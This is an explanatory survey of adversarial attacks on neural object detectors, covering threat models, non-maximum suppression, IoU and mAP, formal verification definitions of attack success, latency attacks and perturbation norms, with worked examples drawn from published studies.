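# Attacks on object detectors by an adversary with small perturbations, white-box access and unlimited queries

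## What is attacked, and what may the attacker do?

An object detector is a program that finds the objects in an image and names each one. It returns a set of boxes, each with a position, a size, a class label such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score. Image classification is a simpler task, in which a program gives the whole image a single label. Self-driving cars, robots, surveillance cameras and some medical imaging systems rely on object detectors.

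Nearly all current detectors are neural networks, and a small change to an image's pixels, often too small for a person to notice, can make a neural network's output badly wrong. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. A classifier fails by giving the wrong label, but a detector may also miss an object, put the box in the wrong place, or report an object where there is none.

Whether such an attack succeeds depends heavily on what the attacker may do. Many studies assume an attacker who has the model's full architecture and weights and may run it any number of times, but may change the image only slightly. Knowing how the detector turns an image into bounding boxes helps explain what those assumptions allow.

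### From the image to the boxes

The input to a detector is a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel. Given a photograph of a street with one car and one pedestrian, the network passes these numbers through many layers and produces far more than two candidate boxes. One-stage detectors, such as the widely used YOLO family, predict boxes directly at every cell of several grids laid over the image. A common layout for a 640 × 640 pixel image has grids of 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells, which gives 8,400 candidates at one box per cell. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that might contain something and then classify and refine each region.

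Every candidate has scores. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds: a probability for each class, and an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object. Detectors that have both usually combine them into one confidence score. In the street photograph, almost all of the 8,400 candidates will score close to zero. The program discards everything below a confidence threshold, say 0.25. Suppose five boxes remain: three around the car, with scores of 0.91, 0.84 and 0.47, and two around the pedestrian, with scores of 0.78 and 0.66.

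Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes the three extra boxes. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the best box that remains. *YOLO26* (2026), an analysis of recent YOLO models, describes deletion as setting a box's score to zero if its overlap with the box just kept reaches a fixed limit, and leaving the score unchanged otherwise. The car box at 0.91 eliminates the other two car boxes, the pedestrian box at 0.78 eliminates the other pedestrian box, and the detector returns two boxes.

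To hide the car, the attacker has to push each of the three boxes below the threshold or move it off the car. If the attack only lowers the best box from 0.91 to 0.20, the box at 0.84 no longer overlaps a higher-scoring box, so NMS keeps it and the detector still reports a car. An attacker can also target NMS itself. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Daedalus that shrinks the predicted boxes until they no longer overlap. NMS then deletes none of them, and the output fills with false detections.

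Some detectors do not use NMS. DETR, short for "detection transformer", makes a fixed number of predictions, one for each of a set of internal vectors called "object queries", which are unrelated to the queries an attacker makes. During training, the Hungarian algorithm matches each real object with exactly one prediction, and the unmatched predictions are trained towards "no object". A second box on the same object counts as an error, so the network learns not to produce one. At run time, only the confidence scores still need handling.

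A YOLO model now uses the same idea. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that most detectors built on convolutional networks, the older type of architecture, still rely on NMS. Their model has two sets of output layers. One learns from several matching boxes per object, which gives a richer training signal, and the other from a single box per object. The model needs only the second set at run time, so it can skip NMS.

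### Measuring overlap and accuracy

NMS and detector evaluation both measure how well two boxes agree, usually by their intersection over union (IoU), which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

For example, one box is 2 units wide and 3 high, with its top-left corner at (0, 0), and another is 3 wide and 3 high, with its top-left corner at (1, 2). Their areas are 6 and 9. They overlap in a square of area 1, which runs from 1 to 2 horizontally and from 2 to 3 vertically. Together they cover 6 + 9 − 1 = 14, because adding the two areas counts the square twice. The IoU is 1/14, or about 0.07.

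Researchers decide whether a predicted box has found an object by comparing it with the ground truth, the correct boxes and labels for the image, which people usually create by hand. The IoU of the predicted box and the correct box must be at least a threshold τ, commonly 0.5. This threshold allows a fairly large error. If a predicted box is the right size but is shifted sideways by a third of its width, the two boxes share two thirds of a box's area and together cover four thirds, so the IoU is exactly 0.5 and the detection still counts.

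The standard accuracy score for a detector is mean average precision (mAP). For one class, say dogs, the evaluator sorts the dog detections by confidence and goes down the list. At each point, precision is the share of detections so far that are right, and recall is the share of real dogs found so far. Average precision summarises how precision changes as recall grows. Suppose a test set contains two dogs and the detector reports three, and only the first and third detections are right. It finds the first dog at a precision of 1 and the second at 2/3, so its average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.83. The mAP is the mean of the average precisions for all classes, and higher is better.

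Papers compute mAP in different ways, so their numbers can look more comparable than they are. Some use a single IoU threshold, often 0.5. Others, including Nguyen and colleagues, use the name only for an average over several thresholds, which gives a lower number for the same detector because the stricter thresholds reject more boxes. The averaged version is standard on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. Jocher and colleagues report between 40.9 and 57.5 mAP (out of 100) on COCO for the five sizes of YOLO26, so even a current detector makes many mistakes on unaltered images.

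### Loss and gradient

A loss is a number that measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. For detectors, it usually adds the errors in class, box position and objectness. The gradient of the loss gives how fast the loss rises or falls as each number one might adjust increases slightly. Training uses the gradient for the weights to change them so that the loss goes down.

An attack turns this around. The weights stay as they are, and the attacker changes the image so that the loss goes up. Winter and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

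$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(x + \delta, \theta, y)$$

where $x$ is the original image, $\delta$ the change to it, $\theta$ the weights, $y$ the ground truth and $L$ the loss. The set $\Delta$ contains all the changes that the attacker may make.

### The threat model

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and may do. With white-box access, the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights, $\theta$ in the formula. The small-perturbation assumption limits $\Delta$, the set of changes that the attacker may make. With unlimited queries, the attacker may run the network on any number of altered images before choosing one. A study must specify the attacker's goal separately, because a detector may resist attempts to make a pedestrian disappear better than attempts to make a phantom one appear, or vice versa.

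Definitions of white-box access vary slightly. Nguyen et al. and Winter et al. include knowledge of the training procedure and training data, while a narrower definition covers only the architecture and weights. The difference matters little for the attacks discussed here, because the architecture and weights are enough to compute all of the network's outputs and gradients.

The three assumptions appear together in research on formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that no attack within given limits exists. *Formal Verification of Object Detection* (Raviv, Elboher and colleagues, 2024) sets out to extend verification tools from image classifiers to detectors. An early version listed the ways an attack can spoil the output (a wrong label, a misplaced box, a missing or extra object) but had no separate threat model. The revised version has a section titled "Object Detection: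 Threat Model", which assumes an adversary who can make only small perturbations to the input, has white-box access to the full architecture and weights, and can query the model without limit. It also regroups the attacker's goals as misdetection, misclassification and overdetection.

Assuming the attacker knows this much makes sense for a proof. If no change within the budget can fool the detector, no attacker with that budget can succeed, however much or little they know and however long they search.

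The attacker acts at run time, after the detector has been trained, by altering an image on its way into the network. White-box access lets the attacker read the weights but not edit them. The threat model therefore excludes attackers who add bad examples to the training data or replace the weights file. It also excludes physical attacks, such as putting a sticker on a road sign. Nguyen and colleagues call changes to the input's pixels "digital" attacks and assume that such an attacker cannot touch the scene, the camera or the steps that prepare the image. Physical attacks often build on digital ones, but they also have to survive changes in lighting, distance and viewing angle.

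### What the statement leaves open

The three-part statement is an incomplete specification. Raviv and colleagues write the budget as |x − x₀| < ε, where x₀ is the original image and x the altered one, but they do not name a norm, the rule that turns thousands of separate pixel changes into one number. They probably mean a cap on each pixel separately, since the early version mentions an allowed "per-pixel noise level of 0.01" and Winter and colleagues call such a cap the most common choice.

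The statement also gives no value for ε. In the experiments of the revised version, Raviv and colleagues tried 17 values on each of 100 images per dataset, or 1,700 tests per dataset, and could prove more at smaller values. In the early version, they tested two small detectors, one that locates handwritten digits and one that locates airport runways. For both, the verifier found successful attacks at high noise levels such as 0.01 and proved that none existed at lower ones such as 0.0001, so calling either detector "robust to small perturbations" is almost uninformative without a value for ε.

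The threat model also doesn't state how long the attacker may compute, though unlimited queries imply that there is no limit. The paper's five-minute limit applies to the verifier. Reading it as a limit on the attacker would make the guarantees look weaker than they are, because when the verifier finishes in time and reports that no attack exists, the attacker can't find one by searching for longer.

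Raviv and colleagues do not formalise post-processing such as NMS, and this omission has the largest practical effect. They also treat only images with a single object. *IoUCert* (2026), a later verification method for detectors, has the same single-object restriction and leaves the interactions between several objects and NMS to future work. When an image has one object and one predicted box, a box that misses the object is a false detection and also leaves the object undetected, so Raviv and colleagues count misdetection and overdetection as equivalent in this setting.

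These proofs don't cover the street photograph, which has two objects and five candidate boxes. An attack test that reports mAP has to run the whole detector, including NMS if the model uses it, because mAP is computed from the final boxes. An attack experiment and a proof can therefore be about different systems even when they share the same three assumptions.

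## What counts as a successful attack?

A success rate or a proof of robustness means little without a definition of success, and success against a detector can be defined in several ways. *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection* (Elboher, Raviv and colleagues, 2024) gives the most explicit definitions. It is the revised and retitled version of the paper by Raviv and colleagues that states the three assumptions together.

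### Three goals as formulas

Suppose an image contains $o_g$ real objects with true boxes $G_i$ and classes $c_i^g$, and the detector returns $o_d$ boxes $D_j$ with classes $c_j^d$. The symbols ∨, ∃ and ∀ stand for "or", "there is" and "for every". A misdetection attack succeeds when

$$Q_1 := (o_g > o_d) \lor \big(\exists i\ \forall j:\ \mathrm{IoU}(G_i, D_j) < \tau\big)$$

In words, the detector returns fewer boxes than there are objects, or some object has no box that overlaps it enough. Misclassification also takes the label into account:

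$$Q_2 := (o_g > o_d) \lor \big(\exists i\ \forall j:\ \mathrm{IoU}(G_i, D_j) < \tau \,\lor\, c_i^g \neq c_j^d\big)$$

Here some object has no box with both enough overlap and the right class. Overdetection swaps the roles of the true and predicted boxes:

$$Q_3 := (o_d > o_g) \lor \big(\exists j\ \forall i:\ \mathrm{IoU}(D_j, G_i) < \tau \,\lor\, c_i^g \neq c_j^d\big)$$

The formula is true when the detector predicts too many boxes, or when some predicted box matches no real object. The detector is robust against an attacker's goal on a given image if the formula for that goal is false for every altered image within the perturbation budget.

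The names suggest three separate failures, but the formulas overlap a good deal. Take a street with a single car, which the detector finds correctly before the attack:

| Effect of the attack | Misdetection | Misclassification | Overdetection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's box disappears | yes | yes | no |
| The box slides off until IoU < τ | yes | yes | yes |
| The box stays, but the label becomes "truck" | no | yes | yes |
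| A second box appears on empty road | no | no | yes |
| The output is right but arrives late | no | no | no |

Elboher and colleagues point out that every misdetection is also a misclassification, because an object without a well-placed box has no well-placed box with the right label. A proof that rules out misclassification therefore rules out misdetection too. But a count of successful misclassification attacks can include misdetections, so it doesn't show how many labels changed.

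Attack papers use narrower terms. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents a family of gradient-based attacks called vanishing, mislabelling and fabrication. The vanishing attack aims to remove every object from the detector's output, whereas misdetection requires the loss of only one. The fabrication attack aims to add a large number of false objects, though a single one is enough for overdetection. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) defines mislabelling as changing only the labels and leaving the boxes where they were. This matches the "truck" row of the table, which shows misclassification without misdetection.

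Broad definitions of success suit a proof because if no altered image satisfies $Q_2$, the attacker cannot turn a stop sign into an umbrella or anything else. In an attack test, a broad definition makes success easier and raises the success rate, so a rate measured with $Q_2$ is not comparable to a rate for forcing one chosen label. Some attacks also fit the formulas better than the usual names. ShiftAttack, which only moves the predicted boxes, falls under "other outputs" in the classification by Winter and colleagues, but it satisfies all three formulas once a box has moved far enough.

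### One box for two objects

In crowded scenes, the formulas can count one box as a detection of two objects. Suppose one pedestrian partly hides another. Their true boxes are both 100 pixels wide and equally tall, and the second is 20 pixels to the right of the first. The detector returns a single box of the same size, halfway between them. This box is 10 pixels from each true box, so its IoU with each is 90/110, or about 0.82. That is enough overlap for both pedestrians, although the detector has found only one person.

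The clause $o_g > o_d$ covers this case because there are two objects and only one box. But it compares only totals. If the attack also creates a phantom pedestrian at the other end of the street, there are two objects and two boxes, so $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are both false even though a real pedestrian is still missing. $Q_3$ is true because of the phantom, so checking all three goals reveals a problem, but not the missing pedestrian.

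The usual remedy is one-to-one matching, which standard mAP evaluation already uses. It takes detections from most to least confident and matches each to at most one real object that is still unmatched. *Hermes Seal* (2026), a proposal for letting vehicles prove facts about their own perception systems, takes its matching protocol from COCO. It also requires the detector to find every object marked as safety-critical, such as a pedestrian or a red light, because an average cannot express that requirement.

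Elboher and colleagues tested only images with one object, so this flaw doesn't affect their results. It would matter if someone applied the formulas to images with several objects, such as street scenes.

### One object and one box

With one true box and one predicted box, the formula for misdetection simplifies to IoU < τ. The formulas for misclassification and overdetection, as written, both simplify to IoU < τ or a wrong label.

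Elboher and colleagues instead equate overdetection with misdetection, and their verifier checks only the overlap. If a detector keeps its box on a stop sign but labels it a speed-limit sign, this is overdetection by the formula, because the reported speed-limit sign does not exist, but the overlap check passes it as safe. The damage is limited because the paper tests misclassification separately, and its runway dataset has only one class, so the label there cannot be wrong. For the traffic signs, which have 43 classes, a "safe from overdetection" result guarantees less than the definition requires.

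A larger gap comes from the design of the networks, which always return exactly one box, with no confidence score and no way to report that nothing is there. Each network has one set of output layers for the box and, where there is more than one class, another for the label. The attacker can therefore only move the box or change its label, so the first and fourth rows of the table cannot occur. In the misdetections that the verifier found, the predicted box lay inside the true one, enclosed it or partly overlapped it. Because these networks have no confidence score, no proof about them can rule out the most direct way to hide a car from an ordinary detector, which is to push the car's confidence below the threshold.

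*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) uses a different criterion, requiring that the candidate box with the highest objectness score overlap sufficiently with the true runway. A phantom box that outscores the runway box violates this requirement, but a drop in the runway box's score from 0.9 to 0.05 does not if the box still ranks first. A system with a confidence threshold of 0.25 would nevertheless report no runway after such a drop.

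A benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) covers suppressed confidence. It uses a small version of YOLOv2 with five boxes in each of 13 × 13 cells, and requires at least one box to predict the object with a score above a set threshold. This property applies to the network's raw output, so NMS can still delete the good box. Suppose one box is 20 pixels off a 100-pixel-wide car, with an IoU of 0.67, and another is 45 pixels off in the same direction, with an IoU of 0.38. The two boxes overlap each other with an IoU of 0.6. If the worse box has the higher score and NMS removes overlaps above 0.45, NMS deletes the better box and the detector misses the car. ShiftAttack exploits this by raising the confidence of badly placed boxes.

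Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, avoid the problem by defining success on the boxes that remain after NMS. Their "object disappearance" occurs when

$$\max_{b \in N(F(x))} \mathrm{IoU}(b, G)\cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{class of } b = \text{class of } G] < \tau$$

where $F$ is the network, $N$ is NMS, $G$ is the true box, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the classes agree and 0 otherwise. The maximum over an empty output counts as 0, so the definition includes suppressed boxes as well as displaced ones. It also includes wrong labels, which makes "disappearance" a slightly misleading name: a car that the detector reports as a truck has disappeared in this sense. Phantoms elsewhere in the image play no part in it.

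### How far does a box have to move?

All these definitions depend on τ. Take a true box of 100 by 100 pixels and a predicted box of the same size, shifted sideways by $s$ pixels. They share an area of $100(100-s)$ and together cover $100(100+s)$, so

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{100-s}{100+s}$$

At τ = 0.5 the detection fails if the box shifts sideways by more than about 33 pixels, and at τ = 0.7 by more than about 18. If the box also moves down, a shift of about 18 pixels in each direction lowers the IoU to about 0.5. These limits scale with the size of the object, so the same shift in pixels does much more harm to small or distant objects. For a sign 40 pixels wide, the limits are about 13 pixels at τ = 0.5 and 7 at τ = 0.7.

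Elboher and colleagues measured the effect of τ on GTSRB, a set of German traffic-sign images. They looked for misdetections at several noise budgets. The table gives their counts for two of them, next to the shift that a 100-pixel box can tolerate:

| τ | Tolerated shift (pixels) | Counterexamples at ε = 0.01 | Images proved robust at ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 25 | 28 | 84 |
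| 0.7 | 18 | 58 | 55 |

The same detector under the same noise looks quite robust at an IoU threshold of τ = 0.5 and poor at τ = 0.7, but much of this difference may have nothing to do with the attack. The detector's mean IoU is only 0.732, so many of its boxes probably fall below 0.7 on unaltered images. Every perturbation budget includes the unaltered image, so a verifier will report that image as a counterexample if the detector already fails on it.

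The last column allows a rough estimate of how many failures the noise caused. Noise of 0.0001 barely changes an image, yet at τ = 0.7 the verifier could not prove robustness for 45 of the 100 images. If the detector failed on most of those 45 even without noise, the larger noise of 0.01 added only about 13 failures to reach 58. This is a guess, since the verifier may have left some of the 45 undecided. The runway detector's mean IoU is 0.52. In a comparison with the method of Cohen and colleagues, which used a threshold of 0.5, 259 of 680 runway tests ended with a counterexample, but many of those boxes may also have missed the threshold without any noise.

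### The true box or the clean prediction

An evaluator can separate the attack's effect from the detector's own errors by comparing the attacked output with the clean prediction, which is the detector's output on the unaltered image. Chow and colleagues build their targets from the clean prediction, for instance by swapping its labels. The clean prediction is also the natural choice for an attacker. Li and Shafto (2024) observe in *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* that an attacker will usually have no ground truth for the image but can always run the model.

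An attack can succeed when measured against the ground truth and fail when measured against the clean prediction, or the reverse. Suppose the clean prediction is shifted 15 pixels to the right of a 100-pixel-wide car, and the attack pushes it 25 pixels further. Its IoU is still 0.6 with the clean prediction but only 0.43 with the car, so at τ = 0.5 the attack succeeds only when measured against the ground truth. Now suppose the clean prediction is shifted 30 pixels to the right, and the attack moves it to 10 pixels left of the car. The attack succeeds when measured against the clean prediction, with an IoU of 0.43, even though it improves the IoU with the car from 0.54 to 0.82.

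For safety, success has to be judged against the ground truth, because a detector that misses the same pedestrian in every altered version of an image is stable but unsafe. For measuring the strength of an attack, Li and Shafto use a sensible compromise: they judge success against the ground truth, but only for objects that the detector found correctly before the attack. This leaves out the objects on which the detector was already weakest. They also set both the IoU and the confidence threshold at 0.3, so a 100-pixel-wide box can shift almost 54 pixels sideways before it counts as lost.

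### What mAP hides

Many attack papers avoid these choices by reporting the fall in mAP, which summarises the overall damage well but does not show what kind of failure occurred. Chow and colleagues attacked a YOLOv3 detector on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, with changes of at most 0.031 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Vanishing reduced the mAP from 83.43 to 0.31, fabrication reduced it to 1.41, and mislabelling with the least likely class reduced it to 1.73. Winter and colleagues got smaller drops when they reran these attacks, and fabrication left an mAP of 37.09, so the near-zero values may depend on the exact set-up. Still, the three original scores are within two points of each other, even though a car's planning software would react quite differently to a road that appears empty, a road full of nonexistent objects and a road where every object is mislabelled.

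These attacks produce similar scores because average precision combines recall and precision. Vanishing attacks sharply reduce recall because the detector misses objects. Fabrication attacks sharply reduce precision by filling the top of the ranking with false boxes. Mislabeling attacks reduce both, since a dog labeled as a cat counts as a missed dog and a false detection of a cat.

Phantoms can also leave average precision unchanged. If every real dog has a detection with a score of 0.9 and a thousand phantom dogs score 0.3, the average precision for dogs is still 1, because the evaluator ranks detections by score and all the real dogs rank above the phantoms.

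Success rates are no easier to compare, because each paper defines its own. Winter and colleagues cite one attack that counts a hit when the detector gives the target label to a box with an IoU above 0.3, and another that requires an IoU above 0.5, plus a confidence threshold that varies by detector, before a detection counts as correct. They propose reporting two further numbers alongside mAP:

- **APloc** is average precision with all the classes merged into one. A dog labelled "cat" still counts as found, so the score reflects only whether the detector locates objects.
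- **Classification success ratio (CSR)** is the share of real objects that the detector both locates and labels correctly. For each real object, the evaluator takes the most confident box with enough overlap and checks its class.

CSR divides by the number of all real objects, so an object that vanishes lowers it as much as one that gets a wrong label. Winter and colleagues' description of CSR as independent of localisation failures is therefore not quite right, and CSR has to be read together with APloc. Suppose a detector finds and correctly labels all ten objects in a test set. If an attack erases four of them, both CSR and APloc fall from 1 to 0.6. If it relabels four, CSR falls to 0.6 and APloc stays at 1. Confident false detections on empty background lower APloc but don't change CSR.

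The benchmark results show why this is useful. On YOLOv3, the attacks CAA and OSFD cut mAP almost equally, by 92.1% and 91.3%. But CAA, a mislabelling attack, reduced APloc by 52.1%, while OSFD, which is designed to cause any kind of error, reduced it by 93.5%. EBAD, a purer mislabelling attack, cut CSR by 51.0% and APloc by only 19.5%.

### Attacks on time

Neither the three formulas nor these scores measure how long the detector takes. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026) distinguishes attacks on integrity, which change the output, from attacks on availability, which make the system less usable. A latency attack targets availability by slowing the system, sometimes without changing the predictions, so a monitor that tracks only accuracy may not detect it.

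Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, present what they describe as the first such attack on a complete detection pipeline. A YOLO network performs the same number of calculations for every image of a given size, so they attacked NMS, whose workload depends on how many boxes pass the confidence threshold. In the worst case NMS deletes nothing. It then compares the first of $n$ boxes with $n-1$ others, the next with $n-2$, and so on, which makes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons. (The paper calls the cost factorial, but it is roughly quadratic, as Gu and colleagues note.)

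Shapira and colleagues compute a single perturbation that works on many images. Their loss has three parts. The first raises the scores of weak candidates, but only as far as the threshold. The second shrinks the boxes, as Daedalus does, so that NMS deletes fewer of them. The third rewards keeping the boxes that the detector found in the clean image. Adding boxes conflicts with preserving the original ones. With all the weight on adding boxes, 19,200 candidates reached NMS, enough for up to 184 million comparisons, but only 18% of the original objects were still detected. A more balanced version produced 13,800 candidates and kept 56% of the objects. In their main result, the attack raised total processing time by 45% with 77% of the original objects still detected. On a video, the processing rate fell from about 40 frames per second to 16.

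In Groundswell, a later attack that Gu and colleagues review, the number of candidates rose 188-fold, from 101 to about 19,000, while the total time rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. They also discuss a sceptical re-evaluation by Monteuuis and colleagues, who tested four attacks on NMS, including Phantom Sponges, against 15 YOLO models. None of the attacks transferred to another YOLO version or model size, but this offers little protection against an attacker who has the weights and can target the exact model. A firmer limit is the number of candidates that a model passes to NMS, which is at most 25,000 for YOLOv5 and 8,000 for YOLOv8. Monteuuis and colleagues concluded from timings with artificial boxes that no attack could exceed a time budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds if NMS ran on a GPU. On a CPU, YOLOv5 could take as long as two seconds.

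Detectors without NMS remove this target, but the software that processes their output may be another. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) attacked the tracker, which links detections between video frames. The tracker compares each new detection with each object it is already following, so phantoms add work, and those that persist add more in later frames. The attack was white-box and used one fixed perturbation per detector. The detectors' own running time stayed within 1% of normal. When each pixel could change by up to 8 of its 255 intensity levels, detection and tracking together took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long with a common tracker, and no frame missed the 33-millisecond deadline. With 32 levels, they took up to 13.54 times as long with another tracker, and every frame missed the deadline.

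## How small is a small perturbation?

The threat model does not specify which norm measures a "small" perturbation or how large the perturbation can be. A change that is tiny under one norm can be enormous under another. Published studies of detectors have used budgets ranging from a small fraction of one brightness step per colour value to 50 steps.

### Three norms

A digital image usually stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 (dark) to 255 (bright). Researchers often divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1, and a change of 8/255 is then a change of eight steps, or grey levels. Write $\delta_i$ for the change to the $i$-th value. The three common norms are

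$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_0 = \text{the number of changed pixels}$$

An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker alter every value in the image, but none by more than eight levels. This usually produces a faint texture over the whole picture. An L2 budget limits the total size of the change, which the attacker can spread across the image or concentrate in one place. An L0 budget limits only how many pixels change, and each may change from black to white. Adversarial Semantic Contours, one of the attacks in the survey by Winter and colleagues, uses an L0 budget and hides an object by altering a few pixels along the object's outline.

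A 640 × 640 colour image has 640 × 640 × 3 = 1,228,800 values. If each moves by the full 8/255, the L2 length of the change is

$$\sqrt{1{,}228{,}800} \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 1108.5 \times 0.0314 \approx 34.8$$

Every perturbation within an L∞ budget of 8/255 also fits within an L2 budget of 35, but the L2 budget also allows much larger changes to individual values. The attacker could move about 1,209 values across the full range from 0 to 1 and leave the rest of the image alone, because the square root of 1,209 is about 34.8. Those values make up 403 pixels, enough to turn a black square of 20 × 20 pixels white, which anyone would notice. In L0, the white square is the smaller perturbation because it changes 0.1% of the pixels, while a faint texture that shifts every value by 8/255 changes all 409,600.

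L2 lengths also grow with the size of the image. Changing every value of a 256 × 256 image by eight levels gives an L2 length of only 13.9, so an L2 budget is hard to interpret without the resolution.

Random noise does much less damage than an adversarial perturbation under the same size limit. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) added random noise of up to 8/255 to COCO images, and the mAP of a DETR detector fell only from 42.1 to 39.9. When they instead computed the perturbation from the network's gradients, under the same limit, the mAP fell below 1.

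### Budgets in use

Attacks now commonly use a budget of 8/255. *Corrupting Attention* uses it, as does AFOG, the strongest earlier attack in that paper's comparison. The other attacks in the comparison had larger budgets, up to 20/255 (0.078), and most of those computed on a substitute model had 16/255.

Verification studies use much smaller perturbations. Cohen and colleagues, from the aircraft maker Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, went no higher than an L∞ budget of 0.002 for what they call white noise. They do not state their pixel scale, but it is almost certainly 0 to 1, which makes 0.002 about half a grey level. On a scale of 0 to 255, the largest brightness change in the same study would be a fiftieth of a grey level, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's aim of modelling plausible changes in light.

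| Budget | On a scale from 0 to 1 | In grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| Largest in the comparison by Jayasundara and colleagues | 0.078 | 20 |
| *Corrupting Attention* and AFOG | 0.031 | 8 |
| Elboher and colleagues, high setting | 0.01 | 2.6 |
| Cohen and colleagues, maximum | 0.002 | 0.5 |
| Elboher and colleagues, low setting | 0.0001 | 0.03 |

The rows for Elboher and colleagues assume the same scale. Many networks also subtract an average from each value and divide by a standard deviation, often around 0.225, before the first layer. A budget of 0.01 measured after that step is about 0.002 in the original image.

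The attack budget of 8/255 is nearly 16 times the largest noise budget that Cohen and colleagues tried. One paper can therefore correctly report that a detector collapses under "small" perturbations while another correctly proves that the same detector is stable under "small" perturbations.

### Less than one grey level

An ordinary 8-bit image file stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. On a 0-to-1 scale, two different 8-bit images therefore differ by at least 1/255, or about 0.004, in at least one pixel value. The set of all images within 0.002 of a given 8-bit image, called a ball, contains no other 8-bit image. If the attacker can only supply an ordinary file, and the network reads that file directly, a proof of robustness within 0.002 establishes no more than running the detector once on the original image.

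This fully applies to one of the two detectors that Cohen and colleagues tested, which locates handwritten digits. They pasted 28 × 28 digit images onto a larger black background without resizing them. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) uses the same fact to check rotations of an image. Many slightly different rotations become identical once a program rounds the pixel values, so the paper's method groups rotations that produce the same image and checks one from each group.

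The runway detector differs because Cohen and colleagues shrank high-quality aerial images to 256 × 256 before passing them to the network. Suppose the original is 2,048 × 2,048 and each input value is the average of an 8 × 8 block of original values. Raising one of those 64 values by one level raises the average by 1/64 of a level, or about 0.00006. The ball of radius 0.002 then contains a vast number of network inputs that real 8-bit files can produce, and a proof covers all of them. Some of these files would have visible specks at full size, because the attacker could raise one pixel in every block by 32 levels and move each average by only half a level.

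All this assumes that the software keeps fractional pixel values after resizing. If it rounds them to whole levels, as some image libraries do, any change that remains after rounding is at least one full level and falls outside the ball.

Resizing can also weaken an attack. Winter and colleagues tested AFOG, which computes its perturbation on a resized image, and it cut a DETR detector's mAP to 13.2. When they resized the attacked images back to their original dimensions, the mAP recovered to 66.6. An attacker who knows the whole pipeline could presumably account for this resizing when computing the perturbation, so it is weak protection under this threat model. Still, a perturbation budget should specify where it applies as well as its norm and size, because a limit of ε at the network's input is different from a limit of ε in the image file.

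### One symbol, several limits

Attacks on the same detectors do not always use ε to mean the same thing. Winter and colleagues ran several attacks on the PASCAL VOC photographs and measured how far the results were from the originals. In EBAD, ε is the L∞ limit on the total change to the image. In CAA, it limits each step of the attack, and the steps add up, so the largest change averaged 43.5 levels at ε = 10. OSFD with ε = 5 produced changes of 7 levels. In Phantom Sponges, which attacks NMS, ε controls the L2 length of the perturbation.

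They also measured perceptual distance with LPIPS, short for "learned perceptual image patch similarity". LPIPS passes both images through a network trained for classification and compares its internal activations, which match human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do. Zero means no difference. These are the averages, with L∞ and L2 on the scale from 0 to 255:

| Attack | Setting | L∞ | L2 | LPIPS |
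|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD | ε = 10 | 10 | 4,224 | 0.11 |
| CAA | ε = 10 | 43.5 | 4,797 | 0.13 |
| OSFD (made on YOLOv3) | ε = 5 | 7 | 8,256 | 0.20 |
| CAA | ε = 30 | 56.1 | 9,464 | 0.31 |
| Phantom Sponges | ε = 70 | 90.0 | 9,746 | 0.23 |
| EBAD | ε = 30 | 30 | 12,339 | 0.40 |
| EBAD | ε = 50 | 50 | 20,282 | 0.62 |

Winter and colleagues highlight OSFD, which has the lowest L∞ of all, at 7. But its LPIPS distance (0.19 in their discussion, 0.20 in the detailed results) is nearly double the 0.11 of EBAD at ε = 10. They conclude that L∞ "completely fails" to model what people can see.

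This comparison is weaker than it looks because OSFD resizes images as part of the attack. Winter and colleagues measured its L∞ at the attack's resolution, but its L2 and LPIPS after resizing the images back. VOC photographs are at most 500 pixels on a side, so they have at most 750,000 values. If no value had changed by more than 7 levels, the L2 distance could not exceed 7 × √750,000, or about 6,060, but the reported average is 8,256. The finished images must therefore differ from the originals by more than 7 levels in places, and some of the perceptual distance may come from the resizing rather than the attack. Resizing clean images to the attack's resolution and back would show how much.

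Their conclusion still holds without OSFD. CAA at ε = 10 changes some values by more than 40 levels and has an LPIPS of 0.13, while EBAD at ε = 30 changes no value by more than 30 levels and has an LPIPS of 0.40. CAA's large changes are presumably confined to a few places. L2 follows LPIPS much more closely than the largest change does. The table is sorted by L2, and the only pair out of order by LPIPS is CAA at ε = 30 and Phantom Sponges.

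Winter and colleagues looked at the images and judged perturbations hardly perceptible below an LPIPS of 0.2 and visible above 0.3. They ran no study with human subjects and call the observation purely empirical. LPIPS also varies between images at the same setting. For CAA at ε = 30, the mean is 0.31 and the standard deviation is 0.13, so the change is hardly perceptible in some photographs and obvious in others.

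L∞ is still the usual choice, largely because it is convenient. An attack program can bring a perturbation back within an L∞ budget by clipping each value separately, and a verifier needs only an upper and a lower limit for each input value. A limit on LPIPS would add a second neural network, which an attacker could also try to fool.

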